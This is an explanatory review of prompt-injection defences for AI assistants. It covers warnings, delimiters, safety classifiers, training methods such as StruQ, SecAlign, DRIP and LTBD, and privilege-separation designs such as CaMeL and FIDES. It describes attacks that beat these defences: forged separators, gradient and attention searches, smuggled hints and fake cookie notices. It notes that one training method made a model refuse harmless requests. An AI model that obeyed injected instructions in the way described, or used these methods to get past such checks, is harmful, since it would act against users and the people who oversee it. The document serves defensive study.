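| Defence | Average success rate of the attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit instructions not to obey injected text | 14.3% |
| Delimiters that label the source of each text | 25.7% |
| Rewording the text before the model reads it | 41.9% |
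| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

A plain warning did best, although it had made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024. Newer models may be better at following one, but the attacks and tasks also differed. Rewording made things worse with two of the models, perhaps because a clear paraphrase of an injection still contains its instructions.

The two guards did worst, but they are general safety classifiers trained to detect harmful conversation. An instruction to change a version number in a file contains nothing offensive, so they are unlikely to block it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about detectors trained specifically on prompt injections. Apple's filters seem to have the same gap as the two guards.

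The defences' effect on task completion varied widely between models. The warning raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed by 42 percentage points, presumably because injections no longer diverted it from the task, but lowered the share for Gemma 3 12B by 17 points. Delimiters lowered Gemma's share by 18 points. With the warning, the success rate for Qwen3-4B, which is close in size to the models on phones, was only 1.4%. A phone maker would have to test each defence on its own model, since even two fairly small models responded so differently.

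GPT-4o mini judged whether each attack had succeeded, and it tended to undercount successes. In a sample that people also checked, it missed 24 of the 60 cases in which they thought the agent had followed the injection. The differences between the defences are probably more reliable than the exact rates, but none of the attacks was tailored to the defence it was tested against.

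## Training models to ignore instructions in data

An app that marks or filters a stranger's text still depends on how the model responds to whatever gets through. A company that controls the model's weights can train that response. In the football coach example, training should make the model report "Reply YES to confirm" as part of the message instead of answering "YES". Some training methods change the whole model, while one of the newest trains only four embeddings.

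### Ranking instructions by their source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions ranked highest, followed by the user's, the model's own output and the results of tools such as web search.

A lower-ranked instruction isn't always an attack. If a developer sets up a bot to sell cars, a customer may reasonably ask it to speak Spanish, but not to sell a car for $1. The training therefore used two kinds of example:

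- For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and gave the parts different ranks. The model learned to answer as if the developer had made the whole request.
- For conflicting instructions, the model learned to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't continue.

The researchers trained a second model to produce injections for web pages, rewarding it whenever it misled the original model. They treated every instruction in a web page as conflicting. The same rule would suit a summary of the coach's message but would be wrong if the user had said, "Do what this message asks."

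Wallace and colleagues report that defence against attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training included no examples of them. The model kept most of its general abilities but sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests.

OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested that model with a handwritten attack that combined several known tricks. In two sets of tests, the model scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 for completing the attacker's tasks. It scored 0.71 and 0.73 on the same kinds of task when the user gave them, so it did the attacker's tasks about as well as the user's. The result doesn't show how much the training helped, because nobody outside OpenAI can test GPT-4o mini without it.

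More recent work adds further ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five and accounts for how serious each violation is. But *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that any such training makes labelling mistakes more dangerous. If an assistant's software labels a stranger's text as the developer's, a model trained to favour developers' instructions will give that text more influence.

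### StruQ's reserved separators

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, reduced the ranks to two, instructions and data. They began with models that could continue text but had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they could teach the distinction from the start. The system works as follows:

1. The app supplies the instruction and the data separately.
2. Ordinary software removes the reserved separators from the data, then joins the two parts with genuine ones.
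3. The model, which has trained on this format, carries out only the instruction before the separator. Some of its training examples had an extra instruction in the data, and the correct reply ignored it.

The second step helps defend against completion attacks, in which the attacker writes a fake answer to the app's request and follows it with what looks like a new instruction. The coach's message, for example, could contain a finished summary, a forged separator and a new task. This attack is less likely to work if the attacker can't use the genuine separator.

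Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on Llama and Mistral models, and every handwritten attack they tried succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automatically optimised attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, StruQ reduced the success rate of TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the attacks, from 97% to 9%. It reduced the success rate of GCG, a gradient search similar to the one behind Neural Exec, only from 97% to 58%. The researchers found little or no loss of usefulness in the models.

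### SecAlign's pairs of answers

StruQ's training shows the model only good answers. *SecAlign* (2024) pairs each good answer with a bad one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to prefer the good one. It uses a method called direct preference optimisation, which makes this quantity as small as possible:

L = −log σ( β [ log( P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

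Here x is the prompt with the injection, y⁺ is the good answer and y⁻ is the bad one. P is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and P₀ is its probability before this training began. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities.

Suppose y⁺ is a summary of the coach's message and y⁻ is "YES". At the start P equals P₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the summary and divides the probability of "YES" by ten, the bracket becomes log 20, or about 3. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.55. Making "YES" even less likely would reduce the loss further.

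The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. It would also be 0.55 if the summary became half as likely and "YES" 40 times less likely. Preference training can therefore lower the loss while making good answers less likely, which is one way it could make a model less useful.

In SecAlign's own tests, optimised attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against two undefended models. With SecAlign, the success rates were less than a quarter of those with StruQ. SecAlign also reported little loss of usefulness.

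Jia and colleagues got much worse results when they tested the published StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. The original tests had relied mainly on one injected order, to output a fixed word, whereas Jia and colleagues used many different tasks. In each cell below, the first score is for seven language tasks, such as correcting grammar and detecting spam, and the second is for multiple-choice questions:

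| Version of the model | User's tasks, no attack | Handwritten attack | Gradient search | Gradient search adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

The adapted search exploits a gap in the filter, which removes the reserved separators but not other tokens that the model processes in nearly the same way. Jia and colleagues built forged separators from the ordinary tokens whose embeddings were most similar to those of the reserved ones. They ran the gradient searches on only 50 language tasks and 25 multiple-choice questions, so the scores are rough.

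The defended models were also less useful than the original Llama, contrary to the earlier reports, which had compared them with a much older model. When another language model compared their answers with the original Llama's, it chose StruQ's 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%, whereas an equally good model's should be chosen about half the time.

### Marking the source of every token

A separator marks only where the data begins, so the model must keep track of that boundary for the rest of the message. Other methods mark every data token by changing its embedding.

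The simplest way is to add numbers to the token's embedding, as instructional segment embeddings (ISE) do. They learn a separate list of numbers for each source during training and add it to the embedding of every token from that source. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, "Reply" were (3, 1) and the list for data were (0.5, −0.2), then "Reply" in the coach's message, which is data, would become (3.5, 0.8).

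ASIDE, the design by Zverev and colleagues mentioned earlier, rotates the embedding instead. In two dimensions, a rotation through an angle θ works like this:

(x, y) → (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

At 90 degrees this becomes (−y, x), so "Reply" moves from (3, 1) to (−1, 3). The new vector has the same length but is at right angles to the original. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and ASIDE rotates them in pairs. The rotation has no learned parameters, but the model needs training to process rotated tokens correctly.

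Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3-8B, from 22.5 to 180 degrees. The separation score rose to 71.4% at 90 degrees and fell at larger angles. The method relies on whoever runs the model to label the data correctly. An email service can easily label incoming mail, but labeling is harder when a user pastes a stranger's message into a request.

DRIP, by Liu and colleagues, learns a change that depends on the token:

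e′ = e + eW + b

The embedding e is a list of numbers, and the table W and the list b come from training. The embedding of a word such as "ignore" can therefore change more than that of "Thursday". Liu and colleagues found that the largest changes tended to occur at the start of the data and in phrases that tried to cancel the original task.

DRIP also reminds the model of its instruction just before it starts the reply. It takes the internal numbers for the last token of the instruction, h_instr, and averages them with the numbers that would normally determine the first word, h_out:

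h′ = ½ h_out + ½ h_instr

In this kind of model, the numbers for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. If the instruction comes before the coach's message, the coach can't change h_instr, but he can still influence h_out, which supplies the other half.

DRIP trains with the same kind of loss as SecAlign, but the same instruction sometimes appears as the real task and sometimes inside the data, where the good answer treats it as content. When asked to put a paragraph into modern language, a model trained with DRIP rewrote the paragraph's question about London's river instead of answering or deleting it. OpenAI's method would teach the model to respond as if the question weren't there. A model trained this way might summarize the coach's message without mentioning his request for a reply.

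These are the results for DRIP, with models of 7 billion and 8 billion parameters:

| Measure | Llama: before → after | Mistral: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Separation score | 21.4% → 80.9% | 20.0% → 70.7% |
| Success of attacks on simulated tool use | 64.2% → 0.5% | 30.3% → 1.5% |
| Answers judged at least as good as a reference model's (ties count half) | 85.4% → 83.9% | 86.4% → 82.8% |
| Exact compliance with formatting instructions | 72.7% → 76.0% | 58.5% → 60.1% |

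Gradient search succeeded 1.1% of the time against the Llama version of DRIP and 3.4% against the Mistral version, compared with more than 66% against every rival method. The rate for Llama rose to 62.8% without the reminder, and to 69.9% without the examples where the instruction was the real task. DRIP's training examples came from the same collection as the separation test, which may have raised its score on that test.

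Some injections still had an indirect effect. When the task was to write a pun and the data contained a question about what a bed is for, the model didn't answer the question, but its pun was about sleep.

Liu and colleagues also tested ISE. Its separation score on Llama was 18.4%, lower than with no defence, and its answers matched or beat the reference model's in only 16.4% of comparisons. The training seems to have failed, so these scores may not be a fair test of the idea. When the researchers replaced DRIP's token-by-token change with a fixed addition for each source, much like ISE, separation rose to 90.1% and no gradient attack succeeded, but usefulness fell by about 7 percentage points. The choice of training examples and the reminder may matter more than exactly how a method marks the tokens.

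### Four trained delimiters

*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds four delimiters, which mark where the instruction and the data each start and end. Ordinary delimiters are made of tokens already in the model's vocabulary, but these have new embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Training adjusts only these four embeddings to make the model ignore instructions in the data.

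To create the training pairs, the researchers ran the original model on each message twice. Its answer to the clean message became the good answer, y⁺, and its answer to the message with an injection became the bad one, y⁻. The loss has two parts:

L = −log P(y⁺ | x) − 0.3 log σ( 0.1 [ log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x) ] )

The first part of the loss raises the absolute probability of the good answer, which SecAlign's loss doesn't do, and the second raises its probability relative to the bad answer. For messages without an injection, training uses only the first part.

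| Model | Attacks similar to those in training | Attacks from the separation benchmark | Answers preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.3% → 0% | 74.5% → 2.0% | 33.8% → 35.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5% → 0% | 75.0% → 2.0% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 89.9% → 0% | 78.5% → 1.6% | 36.0% → 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.8% → 0% | 86.6% → 1.9% | 37.7% → 41.7% |

The zeros are weak evidence that the model resists new kinds of attack, because it had trained on two of the three kinds in that test, and the third combined those two. On another benchmark, CyberSecEval2, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against Qwen and 7.3% of the time against each of the two Llama models.

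The position of the delimiters made a large difference. When the researchers put all four at the start of the prompt for Llama 3.1 and trained them with only the first part of the loss, 23.1% of the attacks in the first test succeeded. The same training reduced this to 0.5% when the delimiters surrounded the instruction and the data. The embeddings therefore seem to work as boundaries, not just as a general warning.

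Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the delimiters and typed imitations of them in five arrangements. The highest success rate was 0.48%. But the training included all five arrangements, and they didn't report a search for new attacks against the finished delimiters.

Comparisons between these methods are unreliable because researchers often train the rival methods themselves. Liu and colleagues measured a separation score of 25.9% for StruQ on Llama, which means the model often answered requests in the data. Zhao and colleagues tested their own StruQ version of Llama 3 8B on the same benchmark, and only 0.4% of the attacks succeeded. Differences in training and scoring may explain the gap, but it is far larger than most differences between the defences.

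### Attacks designed for trained models

Gradient search had failed almost completely against SecAlign in the original tests. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) showed in *May I have your Attention?* that this was partly due to weaknesses in the search. On 50 examples, they found that GCG did about as well on average with random suggestions as with those it gets from gradients. A run's success depended heavily on the random tokens it started from, so a defence that withstands one run may fail against another.

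Their own attack, ASTRA, targets the model's attention. A language model contains many attention heads, and each one determines how much every earlier token contributes to the next step. The shares for one head add up to 1. ASTRA looks for extra text that makes the heads concentrate on the attacker's instruction:

L = Σ w_head × (1 − share of attention on the injected instruction)

If a head gives 15% of its attention to the injected instruction, the term in brackets is 0.85. It would be zero if the head gave all its attention to the injected instruction and none to anything else, including the developer's instruction. The weight w_head is larger for heads that have more influence on the output the attacker wants, and ASTRA drops the least influential three quarters of the heads. After reducing L for several hundred rounds, ASTRA switches to ordinary GCG to finish the attack.

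Pandya and colleagues tested 40 examples against SecAlign and varied how many tokens the attacker could add around the instruction:

| Added tokens | Llama 3: GCG | Llama 3: ASTRA | Mistral: GCG | Mistral: ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Attackers can usually use more than 20 tokens, since an email or web page has room for thousands. StruQ was even weaker, with GCG and ASTRA together using 20 tokens to break 38 of the 40 examples on Mistral and 31 on Llama 3.

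These attacks require the model's weights and the exact prompt, including the user's request, and their only goal was to make the model output one fixed word. A stranger writing to a phone user wouldn't know the exact prompt, but they might have the weights of the phone's model or of a closely related public model. Neural Exec also showed that a search can produce triggers that work with many different prompts.

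Nasr and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning attack that didn't need gradients. It added text before the data and beat StruQ in every case they tested. Most of the successful attempts imitated instructions from the developer in ordinary language, with no forged separator for the filter to remove.

The same study tested Meta SecAlign, a 2025 version of SecAlign for agents that use tools. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the automated search described in the previous section succeeded 96%.

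Nasr and colleagues draw on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Training helped there when it searched for new attacks as the model changed, but it still protected the model only against the kinds of attack included in the search. OpenAI's 2024 method partly followed this approach by training a model to write injections, but it rewarded that model for fooling the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, not the improved version.

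Outsiders have adapted attacks to StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, and all three defenses often failed. The outside test of GPT-4o mini used a fixed attack. Liu and colleagues tested ISE against gradient search, though with a version that barely worked. The evidence for ASIDE, DRIP and LTBD comes from their developers. DRIP's low attack success rate under gradient search is less reassuring because SecAlign also looked safe against GCG before it was tested with ASTRA.

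### Which methods would fit a phone

Only Apple and Google can use most of these methods on the models built into their systems, because they control the weights. An app developer who ships a separate model inside an app can use any of the methods, but has to pay for the training, and the model takes up storage on the user's device.

The instruction hierarchy, StruQ and SecAlign take up no extra space on the phone if the phone maker retrains the shared model, because the new weights replace the old ones. ASIDE adds no weights either, but the software that runs the model has to rotate the embeddings of data tokens. With any method that treats data separately, apps also need a way to tell the operating system which text is data.

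DRIP's table W and list b add about 17 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or 34 megabytes at 16 bits each. Liu and colleagues describe this as 0.21% of the model. But they also retrained the embedding table and the final layer, so an add-on to an unchanged model would need to include new copies of both. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers for each, those copies would take about 2 gigabytes. A phone maker could avoid most of that extra storage by building DRIP into the shared model.

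LTBD needs the least space. Four embeddings of 4,096 numbers each take about 33 kilobytes at 16 bits, almost 5,000 times less than one of Apple's 160-megabyte adapters. Because the model doesn't change, the phone could also leave out the delimiters when the user wants the assistant to follow a message. But the operating system has to insert the embeddings, because an app can't add them through a text prompt. Training them also requires gradients from the model.

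Developers could also use Apple's adapters to train the model for one narrow task, such as summarising messages, although Apple no longer updates the adapter toolkit. Chen and colleagues cite a method called Jatmo, which trains a separate model for each task and reduced attack success to below 1%. A model trained only to summarise is less likely to follow other instructions, but each task would need its own adapter, and this approach wouldn't work for a general assistant.

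It's also unclear how well these methods would work on the smaller models that phones use. The results for StruQ, SecAlign, DRIP and LTBD come mainly from models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, while most on-device models use between 1 billion and 4 billion at a time. The closest evidence comes from the earlier separation tests, in which further training taught a small model, Phi-3-mini, to separate instructions from data but made it somewhat less useful. Those tests didn't include optimised attacks.

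Results vary widely even between models of similar size. When Zhao and colleagues trained four models with a version of SecAlign, attacks from the separation benchmark succeeded 2.7% of the time against Llama 3.1 and 35.4% against Falcon3. A phone maker would have to repeat the tests on its own model, both before and after quantisation, because quantisation alters the weights that the training adjusted.

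## Separating privileges outside the model

Marks, filters and training are all meant to stop a stranger's text from fooling the model. Privilege separation is designed on the assumption that some text will fool it anyway. The system is divided, and ordinary code prevents the part that reads untrusted text from taking sensitive actions itself. For example, if the model that reads the coach's message has no way to send messages, nothing the coach writes can make it send one. This restriction is a deterministic control because it holds whatever the model outputs.

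David C, who regards a language model as a deputy that can always be confused, advises developers to rely mainly on controls outside the model. The worst case to plan for is an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. On a phone, such an attacker might be able to send messages from the user's account, delete photos and open web pages.

### Dropping to the stranger's level

The simplest form of separation is Willison and Bista's rule, mentioned earlier, that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it reads. Let A(p) be the set of actions that person p could take without the assistant's help. After reading text by n people, the assistant may take only the actions that appear in every set:

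allowed = A(user) ∩ A(p₁) ∩ … ∩ A(pₙ)

Almost anyone can send the user a message, but a stranger can do nothing else on the phone. An assistant that has read a stranger's email can therefore only show the user text, such as a summary. A feature that summarises notifications needs no other privilege, so it still works under this rule.

An assistant that must both read and send mail is much harder to fit under the rule. Suppose the user says, "Send Bob the address from Alice's message." Once the assistant reads Alice's message to find the address, it loses the power to send messages from the user's account, because Alice doesn't have that power. The rule applies even if Alice is a close friend, and her message may also contain text she forwarded from someone else. Starting again with an empty context would restore the assistant's privileges, but it would no longer know the address.

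Ordinary software can get around this by passing the address from a model that is allowed to read to one that is allowed to act, without showing the address to the second model.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design of this kind. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is the controller, a piece of ordinary software that stores each untrusted text under a name, such as $VAR1. A request to summarise the latest email works as follows:

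1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the email itself to the quarantined model and stores the reply as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the summary appears on the screen.

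An injection in the email can corrupt the summary, but the privileged model never reads the summary. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then pass it to the privileged model.

Google's assistant had part of this design when Nassi and colleagues attacked it with calendar invitations, but its orchestrator still read event titles. In Willison's design, the orchestrator would have received only a name such as $VAR1.

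Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also assumes that the user's request is safe, which isn't true if the user pastes a stranger's text into it.

### Sending Bob the address with CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions pointed out another gap in the dual-model design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in a file of meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document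 to the attacker without having seen the injection.

Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), deals with this by recording where every value came from. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one step at a time. For the request about Alice's message, the program might look like this:

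```
message = get_latest_message(sender="Alice")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the street address", message)
send_message(recipient="Bob", text=address)
```

The planning model writes all three lines from the user's request alone, before any software opens Alice's message. As the program runs, the interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. The address comes from Alice's message, so it gets that message's labels. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks a policy, such as a rule that the recipient must come from the user or from a list of trusted contacts. "Bob" came from the user, so the interpreter sends the message.

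Now suppose that Alice's message contains an injection and that the quarantined model obeys it completely:

| What the attacker wants | Result |
|---|---|
| Give Bob a false address or a link to a scam | succeeds, because Bob receives whatever the quarantined model returns |
| Stop Bob from getting the address | succeeds, because the quarantined model can report that there isn't one |
| Pass instructions to Bob's own assistant | can succeed, because the instructions travel in the text |
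| Send the message to someone other than Bob | fails, because the program fixes the recipient |
| Add the user's bank statement | fails, because the quarantined model received only Alice's message |
| Delete photos or open a web page | fails, because the program has no such step |

Restricting the quarantined model's output can narrow the first three. Willison's example requires an email address, whose format software can check. A street address has no such strict format, but limiting its length would leave less room for instructions.

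In Apple's terms, the fixed program prevents action poisoning, while the labels limit data poisoning. Labels matter more if the user says, "Send the address to the person Alice mentions." The recipient's name then comes from Alice's message, so the interpreter blocks the outgoing message or asks the user to approve it. The label shows only that Alice's message could have determined the name, not whether the name is wrong.

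### How labels combine

Few values have a single source. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system with exact rules for combining labels. One label lists who may read a value, and another lists who could have written it. When software or a model combines x and y, the result gets these labels:

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

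writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

For example, a model might summarize a message from Alice together with the user's diary. Alice and the user may both read the message, but only the user may read the diary, so only the user may read the summary. The summary's possible writers are the user and Alice. The software shouldn't send the summary to Alice, because it may reveal something from the diary. It also shouldn't use the summary to decide whether to delete a photo, because Alice may have influenced it.

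In FIDES, the planning model chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary assistant, instead of planning the whole task in advance. The software replaces a tool's result with a name whenever reading the result would make the context less trusted. The model can still read the hidden text, but the context then takes on that text's labels, and the policies may block later actions. This resembles the privilege-drop rule, except that the assistant gives up its privileges only when it needs to read something directly.

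FIDES can also give the planning model a limited answer. The planning model might check whether the coach's message requests a reply and receive only "yes" or "no", which carries one bit. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a list of eight gives the coach at most three bits of influence. This is a partial solution when the user says, "Do what this message asks." The quarantined model could choose among replying "YES", adding the practice to the calendar and doing nothing. The coach's wording could affect the choice, but the options wouldn't include sending him the user's contacts.

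Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace from the earlier tests of delimiters and detectors. The percentages here are averages for its four environments, using GPT-4o:

| Agent | User's tasks completed, no attack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 61% | 21 |
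| FIDES with policies | 50% | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks, and hiding text let the agent do more under those policies. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage of FIDES over an ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 percentage points to 16. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES even with the policies, but Costa and colleagues examined these by hand and ruled them out. The cases they excluded across all the agents included injections that changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions, so a count of zero successful attacks doesn't mean the user always received accurate information. The tests also left out the restricted answers, so they don't show how well a yes-or-no question works in practice.

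Labels track copied information, but not what someone can infer from the assistant's behaviour. If the user asks the assistant to message Bob only if Alice is in hospital, Bob learns something about Alice just by receiving a message. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would block almost every outgoing message once the assistant had read something private.

### What CaMeL costs

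CaMeL's developers claim that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but findings differ on how much usefulness it loses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies the design in systems with several agents, calls the loss comparatively modest, while *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger one. When Hu, Jacob and colleagues ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash, no attack succeeded, compared with 41.5% against an undefended agent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. They let the planning model try three times instead of ten to save computing, but this explains little of the loss, since they put the original paper's completion rate for CaMeL at only about 35%.

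The choice of model seems to explain much of the disagreement. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks, CaMeL completed 26.3% of tasks with GPT-4o mini and 52.6% with GPT-5.4 mini. The generated attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time with either model. CaMeL's security therefore depends little on the model, because ordinary code enforces it, but a weak model often writes programs that fail.

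CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026). The planning model has to write a program and rewrite it if it contains an error, and each piece of untrusted text needs another call to the quarantined model.

Some systems use a single model and put only the checks outside it. The system in *Bounded Agents* (2026) reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion on AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points in a strict mode and 8.6 in an interactive one. Both losses are smaller than CaMeL's with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the models differ too much for a direct comparison. A model that has read an injection can still choose any harmful action that the checks allow.

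### Narrower assistants

The best way to reduce these costs may be to build assistants that do less. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend restricting each agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text can't trigger any action with harmful side effects. Besides the dual-model design and programs like CaMeL's, they describe four patterns:

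| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It can't answer questions about what an action returns |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything | An injection can still change the details of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as "yes" or "no" | It suits only tasks that split up this way, and a hostile document can falsify its own answer |
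| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the context once the model has acted on it | An injection pasted into the request can still affect that first action |

An action selector would suit a voice command such as "turn on the torch", which the model can handle without reading any outside content. Map-reduce would suit a search for this month's invoices. A separate model call would examine each file, so a malicious file could at worst be wrongly included in the list.

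Committing to a plan protects the user only if the planned tools are harmless in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can only find and move files. An injection could still make it find private files and move them to a shared folder.

They also consider a user who tells an email assistant to reply with whatever information the sender wants, based on recent emails. The sender influences what the assistant looks for and receives the result. An injection could make the assistant search for something more sensitive and hide it in the reply as invisible characters. Fixing the tools and the recipient in advance doesn't help, because the task already includes a search and a reply to the attacker. FIDES's labels would help, since the sender isn't a permitted reader of the user's other emails. But they would also block an honest reply unless the policy let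 the user approve it.

### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to specify and update security policies. Willison doubts that most people can do this, and says he has trouble with such rules himself. If the policies are too strict, the assistant keeps asking for approval, and users may learn to approve everything.

On a phone, Apple or Google could supply the defaults, but some decisions depend on the user, such as whether Bob may see an address that Alice sent only to the user. A strict policy on readers would block the user's original request to send Bob the address. Costa and colleagues describe a looser policy that lets information go to a new reader if trusted input led to the decision to send it. Bob would then get the address because the user asked for it, but an injection couldn't add another recipient.

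Mistakes in policies can also go unnoticed until they block something useful or allow something harmful. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with static verification, which checks properties of a program before it runs. This can show that a program follows the policy, but not that the policy matches what the user wants.

### Plans that depend on what the assistant reads

A planning model can't always write the program first. If the user asks the assistant to complete every task on today's to-do list, the list determines which tools it needs. Costa and colleagues judged that the right actions depended on what the agent read in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked most of the actions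 in those files by design.

The problem is most extreme in programming tasks. An agent that repairs software needs a description of the fault, but that description may come from a stranger. Hu and colleagues had one agent read the description and another change the files, and passed nothing from the first to the second. The second agent repaired none of the 232 faults in the test, while an undefended agent repaired 61.2%. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *CARI* that a programming agent loses much of its usefulness if it ignores error messages, even when an attacker controls the program that produces them.

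In Hu and colleagues' system, an Explore Agent reads everything but can't act, and it passes only short hints to a Safe Agent that can. A detector checks each hint, and software truncates or blocks any that exceed the length limit. On AgentDojo, with hints of up to 200 characters, the system completed 62.9% of tasks, slightly more than an undefended agent, and attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time. On the Slack tasks, however, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

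Even a short hint can carry far more information than a yes-or-no answer. With about 95 characters to choose from, a 100-character hint can carry up to 100 × log₂ 95, or roughly 657 bits. Hu and colleagues tested how an attacker could exploit this in the programming tasks. They optimised hostile hints for the Safe Agent and added an injection instructing the Explore Agent to copy them out, which it did every time. At least one hostile hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those the Safe Agent eventually took the harmful action, an overall success rate of 4.7%. None of the 11 attacks worked again in five further attempts each, so chance played a large part.

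The system therefore reduces the risk without guaranteeing security. It relies on a capable model being hard to fool with a short text, and the programming tests used GPT-5.2 as the Safe Agent. A small on-device model may be much easier to fool. The triggers that Pasquini and colleagues optimised against public models were only 20 tokens long, so a trigger and a brief instruction might fit into a 200-character hint.

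### Agents that operate the screen

An agent that taps its way through apps seems to need constant feedback from the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to do without it by having the planning model prepare for many possible screens. Their system works as follows:

1. The planning model writes the whole program without seeing the screen, including branches for situations it expects, such as a notice asking the user to accept cookies.
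2. When the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and describes it.
3. A separate model call compares this description with a condition in the program and returns "yes" or "no".
4. The interpreter follows the matching branch, which might click on a button at coordinates supplied by the quarantined model.

These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The tests used OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, so they don't show how the system would perform on a phone.

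Foerster and colleagues report that the system retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure allows the system up to five attempts at each task, and it completed 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had managed without the defence. On the first attempt, it completed only 31, or 28%. The reported improvement of up to 19% for a small model has a similar weakness, because the defended version had three attempts and the undefended version apparently had one.

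An injection can't add a step to the program, but it can influence which branch the interpreter follows. The researchers call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's website. Checking the page's code exposed the trick in simple advertisements but not in more elaborate ones. A second model also had trouble telling false notices from real ones without blocking too many harmless pages.

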